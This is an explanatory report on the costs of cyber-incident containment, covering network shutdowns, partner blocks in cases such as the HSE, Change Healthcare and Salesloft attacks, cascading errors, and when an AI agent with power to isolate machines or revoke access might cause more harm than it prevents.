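In May 2021 Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, deliberately shut down its entire network during a ransomware attack. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, traces the attack to a malicious spreadsheet that an employee opened on 18 March. The attackers spent eight weeks inside the network, taking over administrator accounts and moving into hospital systems. At 01:00 on 14 May they launched the Conti ransomware, and at 02:50 hospitals began to report encrypted systems.

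The HSE then switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the National Healthcare Network, which links hospitals and other health organisations, from the internet. It wanted to contain the attack and find out how far it had spread. PwC confirms that these steps removed the attackers' access.

A smaller quarantine would have been difficult. PwC describes the national network as mostly "flat", with few internal divisions, so that staff could easily reach the applications they needed. This also made it easy for the attackers to move around and left responders few internal borders to close. The Irish state auditor's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (Comptroller and Auditor General, 2022) also describes trust links between domains, which let people logged in to one domain use systems in another.

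The auditor's timeline shows that Beaumont Hospital found malicious activity and alerted the HSE on 12 May, two days before the encryption. PwC found that the HSE did not open investigations into several such detections. Disconnecting a smaller part of the network earlier might have prevented much of the damage, but by then the attackers had already compromised seven hospitals and the HSE's own servers, so isolating one site wouldn't have been enough.

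Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones, and many went back to pen and paper. On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres, and some patients in the middle of treatment couldn't safely continue without new scans because the hospitals couldn't access their treatment plans. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected.

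On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a decryption key, although the government had refused to pay. By 14 June the HSE had decrypted about 47 per cent of its servers. By 21 September, 130 days after the shutdown, it had recovered all of them and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC considers it highly likely that recovery would have taken much longer without the key. The HSE had no list of the clinical systems to restore first, so its teams couldn't begin with the most urgent ones.

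PwC's review allows only a partial separation of the harm done by the attack from the harm done by the disconnection.

| Harm | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Encryption of a reported 80 per cent of the HSE's IT environment | The attack |
| Vaccination system offline for a few hours | The disconnection, since the attackers hadn't encrypted this system |
| No data passing to or from medical devices | Encryption or shutdown of the systems around them; PwC found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the devices themselves |
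| Cancelled appointments and interrupted radiotherapy | Both, in unknown proportions |

The 80 per cent figure came from HSE management. If it is roughly right, most systems would have been unusable even if the HSE had switched nothing off, and the attack caused most of the four-month recovery. The shutdown itself made only the remaining fifth unavailable, and those systems had to stay off until responders knew they were safe. Some of them may have escaped encryption only because of the shutdown, but PwC does not estimate how many. PwC also could not measure the harm to patients, because many records were still on paper and the pandemic and staff shortages were disrupting care at the same time.

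The paper records had much the same effect as GitHub's second set of databases. Hospitals gave patients temporary record numbers and wrote down their care by hand, while the original records stayed unchanged. One surgeon rang a family doctor to ask where a patient due for surgery was, but the patient had already had the operation. GitHub's engineers could compare two electronic logs, but the health service had to match handwritten notes to patients, and staff were still doing so in December 2021. Any long quarantine of a hospital will create this work, whether or not there was an attacker.

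### When the segment controls machinery

The distributor's warehouse also has a cooling system. A small computer called a controller reads the temperature and switches the compressors on and off. This is an example of operational technology (OT). NIST's main publication on the subject, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 revision 3; Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

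The consequences of quarantining the controller depend on how it was programmed. It may keep the cold store at the last set temperature, but its alarms will no longer reach anyone outside the segment. If the temperature sensor is outside the segment, the controller may keep using the last reading while the food gets warm. Or it may stop the compressors when it loses contact. Restoring the network won't make spoiled food safe to sell, so that damage is irreversible. Quarantine may also endanger people, because many large cold stores use ammonia, which is toxic, and a leak alarm that can't leave the segment could delay a rescue.

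Stouffer and colleagues warn that containing an incident may involve shutting down a process or disconnecting its communications, and that responders need to understand and communicate the effects. They suggest including safety staff, operations managers, on-call plant engineers and even the plant's neighbours in the response plan. At an unstaffed remote site, nobody can take over by hand for some time, so the site may need a built-in way to limit the damage until someone arrives. This could itself be a remote shutdown or disconnection.

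A team that quarantines the office network segment to protect a plant's machinery may still stop the plant. Stouffer and colleagues point out that OT may depend on ordinary business systems, so an incident on the office network can force the plant to disconnect or shut down.

The main guidance on AI is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries. It is voluntary and covers AI in industrial plants generally, not containment specifically. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) unless a person is involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", since they can invent plausible but false information.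 "Safety" here means physical safety, so an AI agent that decides to cut off a cooling controller is making a safety decision whenever people or goods depend on that connection, even if it is responding to a purely computer security alert.

CISA and its partners also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose their manual skills. A plant needs those skills once a quarantine has cut it off.

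Leaving the network open also has physical risks. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, describes cyber incidents as a real threat to safety and production. An intruder who can reach the cooling controller can change its target temperature or silence its alarms, and waiting for an engineer gives the intruder more time to do either.

The team can avoid much of the conflict by choosing the right place to cut. Blocking traffic between the office and the plant keeps an intruder in the office away from the controller, and leaves the controller connected to its sensors and local alarms. Some operators are legally required to be able to make such a cut. The cut doesn't help against an intruder who is already inside the plant, and it is safe only if the plant can run without the link. The distributor can test this by disconnecting the link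 for an hour on a quiet Sunday, with an engineer in the cold store to watch the temperature and restore the link if the cooling stops.

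## Blocking a supplier or customer

A partner block closes an organisation's own side of its connection to a supplier or customer. For example, a haulier's account on a food distributor's API might start downloading the whole customer list instead of the day's load lists, probably because somebody has broken into the haulier. The distributor can't isolate the haulier's computers or quarantine its network, because they belong to another firm, so it can only block the haulier. The block takes effect as quickly as host isolation, but the distributor can't undo it alone, because the haulier also has to agree to reconnect.

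### Ways to block a partner

Programs at two firms usually authenticate to each other with a secret. An API key is a long secret that a program sends with every request. OAuth, a common standard for connecting applications, uses a short-lived access token to reach the data and a refresh token to get new access tokens. If responders revoke only the access token, an attacker who holds the refresh token can use it to get another. Nobody can reactivate a revoked token, so an administrator has to authorise the connection again and create a new token.

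The party that manages a credential has to revoke it. In 2025, an attacker stole tokens from Drift, a chat application from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company replaced the keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. But some customers had connected Drift to other products with their own API keys. Salesloft couldn't revoke those keys and had to ask each customer to revoke them in the other product.

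A company can also close its network link to a supplier or customer, which is often a VPN. This stops malware from spreading over the link and also blocks all other traffic. Either company can close the link, but it works again only when both ends are open.

Blocking a partner's mail protects staff from messages that an attacker sends from the mailbox of a real employee there. It also stops invoices and the partner's own explanations of what happened. If the mail server refuses a message permanently, the sender gets an error and has to resend it after the block ends. If the refusal is temporary, the sending server usually keeps trying for a few days. Some filters discard the message silently, so neither side knows it is missing.

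Blocking a software supplier works differently. Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish. Many companies download packages through an internal store that can block them. A block prevents new installations but doesn't remove copies that are already running. It can also keep out the corrected version if it covers the whole package and not just the bad release.

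| Method | What it stops | What it leaves open | Who restores the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke tokens or keys | The partner's programs from reading or changing data | Other credentials, and data the attacker has already copied | An administrator who authorises a new token or key, and the partner, which has to use it |
| Disable an application on a shared platform | Every customer's connection between the two products | Each product on its own | The platform's operator, then often each customer |
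| Close a network link | All traffic over that link | Mail, websites and other links | Both firms |
| Refuse mail or a domain | Messages from the partner, or visits to its websites | Telephone calls and links between programs | The firm that set the block; the partner resends what it refused |
| Block a package | New installations and updates | Copies already in use | The firm that set the block, once the publisher has a clean version |

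### Two firms have to agree

The distributor's analysts can examine a clerk's laptop before releasing it, but they can't examine the haulier's servers and have to rely on the word of the haulier or an outside expert. The haulier may also have doubts about the distributor, since an attack on a shared connection could have started at either end.

Suppose the distributor revokes the haulier's key at 03:05 and learns at 03:40 that a haulier employee was testing new route-planning software. The distributor issues a new key immediately. But the haulier's security rules require a written explanation before anyone installs a key from a partner that has reported a break-in, and the person who can approve it starts work at nine. The lorries leave at six without load lists, and the distributor loses the morning's deliveries even though it corrected its mistake within 35 minutes.

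### Change Healthcare: the advice changes in two days

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which merged it with its subsidiary Optum in 2022. TechTarget's *Change Healthcare cyberattack fallout continues* (2024) reports testimony by UnitedHealth's chief executive that attackers entered on 12 February 2024 through a remote-access portal that did not require multi-factor authentication. They launched ransomware on 21 February.

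Change then disconnected its own systems to protect its customers, so hospitals lost its services whatever they did. The American Hospital Association, a trade body with nearly 5,000 member organisations, issued an advisory the next day. *UnitedHealth Group's Change Healthcare Experiencing Cyberattack that Could Impact Health Care Providers* (2024) recommended that disrupted or potentially exposed organisations consider disconnecting from Optum until someone had independently deemed it safe. Change had already said it believed the problem was limited to its own systems. Optum also provides data services, pharmacy care and treatment, so the advice covered services that were still working.

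The American Hospital Association asked Change how confident it was about the other systems. On the afternoon of 23 February, Change began telling customers that it had a "high-level of confidence" in those systems. The association narrowed its advice a day later in *UnitedHealth Group's Change Healthcare's Continued Cyberattack Impacting Health Care Providers and Patients* (2024). It still told members to consider disconnecting from the applications that Change listed as unavailable. For unaffected systems, it told each organisation to weigh staying connected against the clinical and business disruption that disconnecting could cause. It also told members to check Change's information for themselves.

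A hospital loses almost nothing that day by disconnecting from an application that is already down, and the block protects it later if the supplier restores the application too early. Cutting a working link, however, ends a service immediately to guard against a danger that may not exist. The first advisory did not distinguish between these cases. The association did so two days later, after a statement from the supplier.

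Kaufman Hall's *Responding to the Change Healthcare Cyberattack*, a consultancy's note to its hospital clients, confirms that many healthcare organisations also cut their own links to Change, but gives no number. No one counted the hospitals that cut working links to Optum in response to the first advisory.

The best-known figures on the harm come from a survey that the association sent to all American hospitals in March. Riggi (2024), in *Testimony of the American Hospital Association*, told a congressional committee that the responses represented 960 hospitals. Of these, 74 per cent reported a direct impact on patient care, such as delays in authorising needed treatment, and 94 per cent reported a financial impact. A third had more than half of their revenue disrupted. These percentages measure the whole outage, including the ransomware and Change's shutdown of its own systems, so they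 don't show how much harm hospitals caused by disconnecting themselves. That harm was probably a small part of the total, because Change's services were unavailable either way. The survey may also overstate the harm, because the association was asking the government for financial help at the time and hospitals with serious losses had more reason to answer.

Change restored nearly all its pharmacy services in early March and its electronic payments platform by 15 March, 23 days after the attack. It began releasing its claims software to customers a few days later. Some functions were still unavailable in mid-April.

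### C-Edge: one block reaches nearly 300 banks

Change Healthcare disconnected itself before its customers could block it. In India, the operator of a shared network disconnected a supplier, which also cut off the supplier's customers from the network.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the country's retail payment systems. C-Edge Technologies, a joint venture between the State Bank of India and the IT company TCS, connects small cooperative and rural banks to them. On 31 July 2024, NPCI announced in its statement *Interruption in retail payments* that ransomware had possibly hit some of C-Edge's systems and that NPCI had temporarily isolated the company to protect other users of the network. It said that customers of banks served by C-Edge would be unable to use the payment systems in the meantime.

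Two unnamed sources put the number of affected banks at nearly 300, according to Reuters' *Ransomware attack forces hundreds of small Indian banks offline, sources say* (2024). KPMG (2024) estimates that the attack affected between 0.5 and 1 per cent of India's payment volumes. The block therefore had little effect on the national network, but it was nearly total for those banks' customers, who had trouble transferring money and withdrawing cash. KPMG also traces the attack to Brontoo Technology Solutions, a firm that worked with C-Edge, which places the break-in two companies away from the banks.

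NPCI reconnected C-Edge on 1 August. The Week's *NPCI re-establishes connectivity with C-Edge after ransomware attack* (2024) reports that customers had been without services since 29 July, about three days, although NPCI's two statements are a day apart. NPCI doesn't give the hour at which it isolated C-Edge, so the ransomware itself may have caused part of the outage before then. According to KPMG, NPCI had known about the attack since 26 July.

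Reconnection required a review by an independent forensic auditing firm. NPCI (2024) reported that C-Edge had isolated the infected systems and that the auditor had scanned the rest and found them clean. C-Edge could reconnect before it had finished all its repairs, which helps to explain how it returned so soon. The attack hadn't reached the banks' own systems, but they had lost access to payments because they connected through C-Edge.

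### Salesforce and Salesloft: ten days on suspicion

Companies keep their customer records on Salesforce's platform, and other firms' applications can connect to it. Drift was one of these applications. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data out of many companies' Salesforce accounts, looking mainly for passwords and keys to other systems.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) states that the company disabled the connection to Drift altogether at 04:09 UTC on 28 August. By 19:16 that evening it had disabled every integration with Salesloft's products, including the main sales platform, which had shown no sign of an attack.

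The wider block lasted just under ten days, until 7 September, when Salesforce restored every Salesloft integration except Drift. Salesforce said it did so because the security firm Mandiant had independently validated Salesloft's repairs.

Salesloft's customers could still work during those ten days, but the two products no longer shared anything.

| Work | During the block |
|---|---|
| Emailing and telephoning customers from Salesloft | Continued |
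| Recording those emails and calls in Salesforce | Stopped |
| Importing new contacts | Possible from files and some other products, but not from Salesforce |
| Changing a customer's details | Each product kept its own version |
| Sales forecasts in Salesloft | Out of date or inaccessible |

The two sets of records diverged, as GitHub's databases had, so Salesforce's decision to restore the link on 7 September didn't end the disruption for everyone. According to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), the company's public incident log, staff had to contact each customer and help reconcile the data before switching that customer's synchronisation back on. Salesloft closed the incident on 29 October, 52 days after the link returned.

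Orum's *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025), a notice from a sales software company outside the dispute, warned customers who used both products that they might see errors that Orum hadn't caused and couldn't fix.

Mandiant later found no compromise of the Salesloft platform, but Salesforce couldn't have known that when it imposed the wider block on 28 August. The attacker had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account for months, and Mandiant found signs of limited reconnaissance around the main platform. On the day of the block, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) widened its warning from Drift's Salesforce connection to every token that Drift stored. Mandiant's final summary dates the suspicious activity up to 5 September, more than two weeks after the first revocation. Waiting for an outside review was reasonable, although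 the wait harmed Salesloft's customers.

### Two cases from 2026

On 7 April 2026 ransomware hit ChipSoft, which supplies software to about 70 per cent of Dutch hospitals. DutchNews.nl's *Hackers breach software firm handling patients' medical records* (2026) describes a confidential memo in which Z-CERT, the Dutch healthcare sector's cybersecurity centre, advised customers to cut their VPN connection to the company. IO+'s *Cyber attack hits Dutch patient records holder ChipSoft* reports that at least eleven hospitals did so and took their patient portals offline. According to The Record's *Dutch hospitals face disruptions after ransomware attack on software provider ChipSoft*, ChipSoft had also disabled connections to several of its own platforms as a precaution, so some links were blocked at both ends.

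Two weeks later the responsible minister, Sterk (2026), told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Langdurige Zorg, Jeugd en Sport* that the attackers had stolen patient data from organisations that used ChipSoft's cloud, among them family doctors, pharmacies and an eye hospital. They had taken nothing from institutions that ran the software themselves or had another firm run it. Cutting the VPN may have worked, or the attackers may never have tried to use it, and the letter doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

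The other case concerns Stryker, an American medical equipment maker that was attacked on 11 March 2026. One of its products, LIFENET, sends heart tracings from ambulances to hospitals so that doctors can confirm a heart attack before the patient arrives. That day McHenry Western Lake County EMS System, an ambulance network in Illinois, told its crews that the software was down and that they should suspend all such transmissions. Its *LifeNet Software Down* (2026) instructs crews to radio in their own reading of the tracing instead.

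In its *Customer Updates* (2026), Stryker gave a different account, writing on 12 March that LIFENET was working normally and that some hospitals and makers of ambulance-record software might have paused transmissions themselves. Both accounts could be true if someone between the ambulances and Stryker had closed a connection, because the crews would see the same failure. But Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* quotes a CNN report that the attack had apparently disrupted LIFENET. If Stryker was right, some crews lost a tool for treating heart attacks because of a precaution against a system that the attack hadn't touched.

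The hospitals had some reason to be cautious about Stryker's assurances. The company said on 12 March that it had detected no malware, and on 15 March that there was no evidence of any. On 23 March it reported that the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands and hide. The file couldn't spread to anyone else, so Stryker's assurance to its customers was still correct, but part of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

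### Reconnecting

A blocked partner usually needs an attestation to be reconnected, which is an outside firm's written statement of what it examined and found. UnitedHealth promised third-party attestations before Change's services resumed, and Stryker published an assurance letter from the security company Palo Alto Networks twelve days after its attack. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, had insisted on "full transparency and security assurances" before anyone reconnected to Change.

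An attestation is better evidence than the partner's own word, but the partner often hires the examining firm itself, as Salesloft hired Mandiant. A finding of "no evidence of compromise" also means less if the partner kept few logs. The customer should check which systems the attestation covers and up to what date, since an attacker can return afterwards. Large companies can get a well-known firm to start within days, but a haulier with forty lorries may struggle to find or pay for one. Requiring an attestation could therefore keep a small partner disconnected for much longer.

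Kaufman Hall advised hospitals to decide during the outage what they would require before reconnecting, including their own technical checks and the documents they wanted from Change. Doing this early takes little effort and avoids an argument later, when both sides are in a hurry.

A partner should find and close the attacker's way in before anyone issues new credentials. When Salesloft first revoked the Drift tokens, it asked administrators to log in again and authorise new ones. Mandiant later established that the attacker had obtained the old tokens from Drift's own cloud environment, so if the attacker still had access there, the new tokens were no safer. After the ChipSoft attack, Z-CERT reported that organisations were getting new login details as systems came back online, according to VPN Central's *ChipSoft ransomware attack disrupts Dutch hospital software, with spillover reported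 in Belgium*.

Work that piled up during the block then has to go through alongside the new day's work. If λ items arrive each day, staff can process μ a day, and the block lasts *D* days, the time to clear the backlog is

*T* = λ*D* / (μ − λ).

Suppose the distributor and the haulier exchange 200 delivery records a day and can handle 250. A three-day block leaves 600 records waiting. Once the block is lifted, staff can clear only 50 of these a day on top of the new ones, so they need twelve days to catch up. A firm that normally runs close to its limit takes much longer, and one already at its limit can't clear the backlog without extra help.

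In Riggi's figures, 60 per cent of American hospitals also thought they would need between two weeks and three months to return to normal after Change had restored everything. Hospitals had to submit the held claims, resubmit those that insurers had rejected in the meantime, and match payments to patients. Kaufman Hall explains that hospitals were receiving money without data showing what it was for, so they couldn't post it to the right accounts.

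Contract deadlines can turn a delayed payment into a permanent loss. Insurers set deadlines for claims, and without a waiver, a hospital that files late may never receive the money. Riggi asked insurers to waive these deadlines for the whole outage. Kaufman Hall also warned hospitals that the unposted money could weaken their accounts just before lenders tested them against the terms of a bond.

A contract may also stop a customer from switching to another supplier. Senator Ron Wyden told a hearing that exclusive contracts had prevented more than a third of healthcare providers from leaving Change. Kaufman Hall expected providers who could leave to need weeks or even months to get an alternative working. Once the alternative works, a customer may have little reason to return. A supplier that loses business through a mistaken block may also claim damages, and its success will depend on what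 the contract says about suspending a connection for security reasons.

### If an agent had decided

People made the decisions in all these cases, over hours or days. An AI agent with permission to revoke tokens or close links could have acted within seconds. That speed would have helped greatly with the stolen Drift tokens, because the attacker copied data for ten days and the tokens were revoked two days after that.

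But a block this fast didn't have to cover the whole partner or require an AI agent. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of network addresses, and that customers should treat a successful login from any other address as suspect. A company that had already restricted Drift's access to those addresses could have refused the attacker's requests automatically and kept its real connection to Drift.

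Cutting off a whole partner in seconds offers less. NPCI's outside review and Salesloft's ten days would have been no shorter if a machine had made the first decision. An agent that acts an hour sooner gains an hour of protection, which matters a great deal if an attacker is moving through the link. If the agent is wrong, the connection may be down for several days, because the agent can lift its own block but can't make the partner trust the connection again.

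An agent would also decide with less information. The American Hospital Association had a day to consider its first recommendation and still had to narrow it after the supplier answered questions. An agent that followed the first version literally would have cut working links to Optum on 22 February and kept them cut on the 24th unless someone had told it the advice had changed.

People also lose the time to prepare. The association told hospitals to ready their manual procedures in case Optum's services stayed unavailable, but a pharmacist whose connection disappears in the middle of a prescription gets no such warning. The blocked partner may not know what happened either. On 28 August, 43 minutes after Salesforce announced the block, Salesloft wrote in its public log that it was investigating reports of disconnections. Almost three hours later, it gave Salesforce's decision as the cause.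 If an automated system had made that decision instead of a person at Salesforce, Salesloft might have spent longer looking for a fault in its own software.

The distributor could let an agent take a smaller step at three in the morning, regardless of who should authorise a full block. The agent could refuse the haulier's requests for the customer list but keep answering its requests for load lists, so that the lorries still leave at six. The distributor would have to build its API in advance to allow this. It would also have to accept that an intruder at the haulier could keep reading each lorry's destination until someone is awake to decide on a full block.

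## How one wrong action becomes many

If Defender isolates the order clerk's laptop by mistake, the food distributor loses an order form and perhaps a delivery. Most organisations could tolerate that once. The harm grows when the software acts often, when one fault affects many machines at once, when other machines depend on the one it cuts off, and when the software's own actions look like a new attack.

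### A small error rate and many actions

Suppose each containment action is correct with probability *p*, the precision of the detector behind it. If the errors are independent, so that one mistake makes the next no more or less likely, then the chance that *n* actions are all correct is *p*ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrong action is

1 − *p*ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 63 per cent. The first row below uses 0.91, the precision of Vallabhaneni and colleagues' trained policy on the Los Alamos login records.

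| Precision | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 61% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a system takes *n* automatic actions with precision *p*, an average of *n*(1 − *p*) will be wrong. At a precision of 0.99, that is one in every hundred. A small firm with three automatic isolations a year would take 23 years to reach the point where it had more likely than not made a wrong one. A large company with a hundred a month should expect about one wrong isolation every month, so it needs staff who can find and release the machine.

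A single attack can also involve many actions. If the software disables twenty accounts, and each decision has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of locking out at least one innocent employee is 18 per cent.

### What Defender's 99 per cent measures

Microsoft bases its figure of 99 per cent or higher on data from real use. Each time a detector fires, Defender classifies the result as a true or false positive, using machine learning, signals from several products and expert judgement. New detectors first run in audit mode, which records their results without acting on them. Microsoft then releases them gradually if they meet its quality requirements.

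This is better evidence than a staged test, because it covers real attacks and real harmless activity. But a detector that behaves identically everywhere can still have a much lower precision on one customer's network. Let *b* be the share of examined events that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Its precision is then

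*p* = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security operations centres in which only 0.01 per cent of alerts were associated with true attacks. With that value for *b*, a detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks reaches a precision of 99 per cent only if it wrongly flags fewer than one in a million harmless events. The same detector has a precision of 91 per cent on a network with a tenth as many attacks, and with a hundredth as many, about half of the events it flags are harmless.

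The 90 per cent figure is invented, and Defender evaluates whole incidents assembled from many signals, so attacks probably make up a larger share of what its detectors examine. Precision is still lower on a quiet network than on a heavily attacked one. It is also lower on a network with unusual but harmless software, such as an old warehouse program that copies files between machines every night, much as an intruder might.

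A customer can't easily check the figure from its own experience. If the true precision were only 90 per cent, ten actions in a row would all be correct about 35 per cent of the time. Ruling out a precision below 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 actions without a mistake, which would take a firm with three isolations a year about 100 years.

Microsoft also does the classifying itself, partly with machine learning and correlation, which the detectors also use. If the classification and the detectors share a blind spot, Microsoft counts a mistake as a success. Precision also doesn't measure missed attacks or the harm a correct verdict causes. If Defender correctly finds that an attacker controls an administrator's account and disables it, the verdict is a true positive even if nobody else can run the payroll that day.

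An error rate of 1 per cent would mean 680 wrong disruptions among the 68,000 attacks that Defender disrupts each month across all customers. This is only a rough estimate, because Microsoft's precision figure is based on detector verdicts, and one disruption may draw on several of them.

### One fault on many machines

The formula 1 − *p*ⁿ assumes independent errors, but computers in the same company usually run the same operating system, business programs and detection rules. If a rule flags a harmless program as malware on one machine, it will probably do so on every other machine that runs the program.

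In a hypothetical warehouse, each of a hundred identical computers has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly isolated. The errors could be independent, or a single shared fault could cause all of them.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrongly isolated | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is wrongly isolated | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrongly isolated | Practically zero | 1% |

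The average is the same, and the shared fault makes it less likely that anything goes wrong. But it also raises the chance of losing every computer at once from nearly zero to one in a hundred. A warehouse worker who loses one computer can borrow a colleague's, but if all of them drop out, the warehouse stops, and a technician who needs ten minutes for each machine will be busy for almost 17 hours. Spare computers won't help if they run the same rule.

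McAfee's update of 2010 was a shared fault of this kind. Prinos and Brush, of the security company Horizon3.ai, found a milder fault in a Defender rule in May 2026. They built a laboratory network of eight computers protected by Defender and attacked it repeatedly with their company's automated testing tool. The rule is meant to stop programs from stealing passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. It fired 55 times in eight experiments, and 38 of those times it flagged svchost.exe, the same file as in the McAfee case. Most of the other programs it flagged were also ordinary system programs.

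The count is incomplete because Defender reports this kind of event at most once an hour for each process, so the rule may have caught some attacks that weren't recorded. The rule blocks only a single action by a program, and Prinos and Brush don't report that it disrupted the machines. But every Windows computer runs svchost.exe, so a rule that isolated machines and had the same fault could cut off all of them.

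Using different AI models may not prevent shared mistakes either. In the same experiments, two AI agents chose which Defender protections to switch on. One used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model from Anthropic, and the other used a much smaller security model from Cisco. In six of eight trials, both chose the same three protections, including the misfiring rule. The agents picked from a short list that software had already filtered, which explains some of the agreement. Still, before relying on a second agent to check the first, a company should find out whether the two make different mistakes.

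A company can catch many shared faults by introducing a rule in stages. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft recommends running such rules in audit mode for 30 days, adding exceptions for the company's own programs, and only then letting the rules block anything. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced further controls over how customers introduce security changes, partly to protect critical systems from avoidable disruption. However, the network goes without the new protection during the trial. If attackers are already using the technique that the rule detects, 30 days is too long, and a company may reasonably test the rule on a few dozen varied machines for an hour instead.

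### Machines that depend on the one cut off

A wrong action also harms machines that the software never touched. In 2002, Toth and Kruegel proposed a way to estimate this harm. They objected to response systems that matched each type of attack to a fixed countermeasure, because a countermeasure such as a new firewall rule can also cut off legitimate users.

One model describes a network's services and users, the routes between them, and what each depends on. For each possible response, the software works out which services each user could still reach and adds up the harm from losing the rest. It then chooses the response that meets the security need with the least harm to legitimate users.

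*Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (2019) uses a similar map. It gives each service an availability *a* between 0 (unavailable) and 1 (full service) and distinguishes three kinds of dependency. A service with a strict dependency needs all its suppliers, one with a redundant dependency needs any one of them, and one with a degraded dependency has the average availability of its suppliers.

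Four parts of the distributor's network are enough to show how this works. The costs are invented.

| Part | What it depends on | Cost per hour when unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Login server | Nothing | €0 |
| Stock database | The login server (strict) | €300 |
| Order desk | The login server and the stock database (degraded) | €200 |
| API that sends load lists to the haulier | The stock database (strict) | €500 |

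If *w* is the hourly cost of losing a part completely, the cost of a response is the sum over all parts:

*C* = Σ *w*(1 − *a*).

Isolating the order desk costs €200 an hour, because nothing else depends on it. Isolating the stock database stops the API and halves the order desk's service, since the clerk can still log in and write down orders but can't check the stock. This costs 300 + 100 + 500 = €900 an hour. Isolating the login server stops everything and costs €1,000 an hour. An AI agent that looked only at each machine's own cost would pick the login server as the cheapest to isolate, when it is the most expensive.

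Now suppose the distributor adds a second login server, and either one is enough to keep the business running. Isolating one costs nothing, but isolating both stops the business and costs €1,000 an hour. Software that checks each isolation against the original map will find a cost of zero both times and approve both. To avoid this, the software has to update the map after every action, including actions by people or other security products.

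The accuracy of the result depends on the map, and companies often have a poor one. *Approaches to Modeling the Impact of Cyber Attacks on a Mission* (2017) describes an automated analysis of a network that monitored an electricity supply. The analysis showed that all the operators' screens contacted one server first and used a second only if the first was unavailable. The operators hadn't known this, and they changed the configuration afterwards. Another research group tested several tools that discover dependencies automatically, judged them inadequate and built its models by hand with the help of experts. A map made by hand goes out of date whenever someone installs a new program.

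Hourly costs also leave out the lasting effects of a short interruption. In the example, cutting off the login server for 43 seconds costs about €12, but an interruption of the same length at GitHub disrupted its service for more than a day. The model is still useful for ranking responses, and it would keep an agent from isolating the login server to protect a printer. A team that wants a realistic total has to add the cost of repairing data and restarting failed jobs.

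### Containment that looks like an attack

Containment causes failures, and many detectors treat failures as signs of attack. When Defender blocks an account, programs that use it keep trying to log in, which can look like someone guessing passwords. When a server disappears, other machines search for it or try its backup, which can look like an intruder exploring the network. When an isolated computer stops reporting to a monitoring system, it looks as if an attacker has switched off the monitoring.

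If software contains more machines or accounts in response to these failures, it causes more failures. Suppose each wrong action leads on average to *r* further wrong actions. If *r* is below 1, the average total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

If each wrong action triggers *r* more on average, the expected total, including the first, is two at *r* = 0.5 and ten at *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1 or above, the expected total is limited only by the number of machines and accounts the software can reach.

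In Prinos and Brush's laboratory, alerts from earlier test attacks stayed open in Defender and raised the computers' risk scores. During later tests, Defender contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped the testing tool so early that several runs in a row produced almost no results. The researchers had to close the old alerts, release the machines and reset the scores between tests. They couldn't automate the release of contained users, so someone had to do it by hand in Defender's portal.

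Defender's verdicts here were correct, since every test was an attack. But old alerts counted towards new decisions, which is dangerous for an ordinary company. If a harmless program causes a dozen false alerts on a machine and nobody closes them, the next false alert may be enough to trigger containment.

Old alerts don't explain everything the researchers saw. Defender's account containment blocked 111 connections and sessions in a test on 18 May and 991 in a test on 20 May, although the configuration hadn't changed. After the researchers began clearing the old alerts fully, the starting counts were much lower, at 2 and 71, but one later test still recorded more than 900. A company that tests Defender's automatic response once can't assume it will respond the same way two days later.

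People can also complete the loop. Marcio Enriquez, a student at the college of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, saw an example in spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a fraudulent website, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Within minutes, Defender detected this, disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several computers.

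The organisation's analysts didn't know that Defender had done this. They saw restrictions appearing on one computer after another and at first concluded that an intruder was moving through the network. They escalated the incident as an emergency, involving the heads of security, and found only after further investigation that Defender's measures had caused the disruption.

Defender correctly detected the stolen password, so Microsoft's method would count this as a true positive. The organisation still had to deal with an emergency, and the disruption would have been far worse if the analysts had quarantined a network segment to stop an intruder who wasn't there. Enriquez sees the case as evidence that automated containment works quickly and that people can find its effects hard to recognise.

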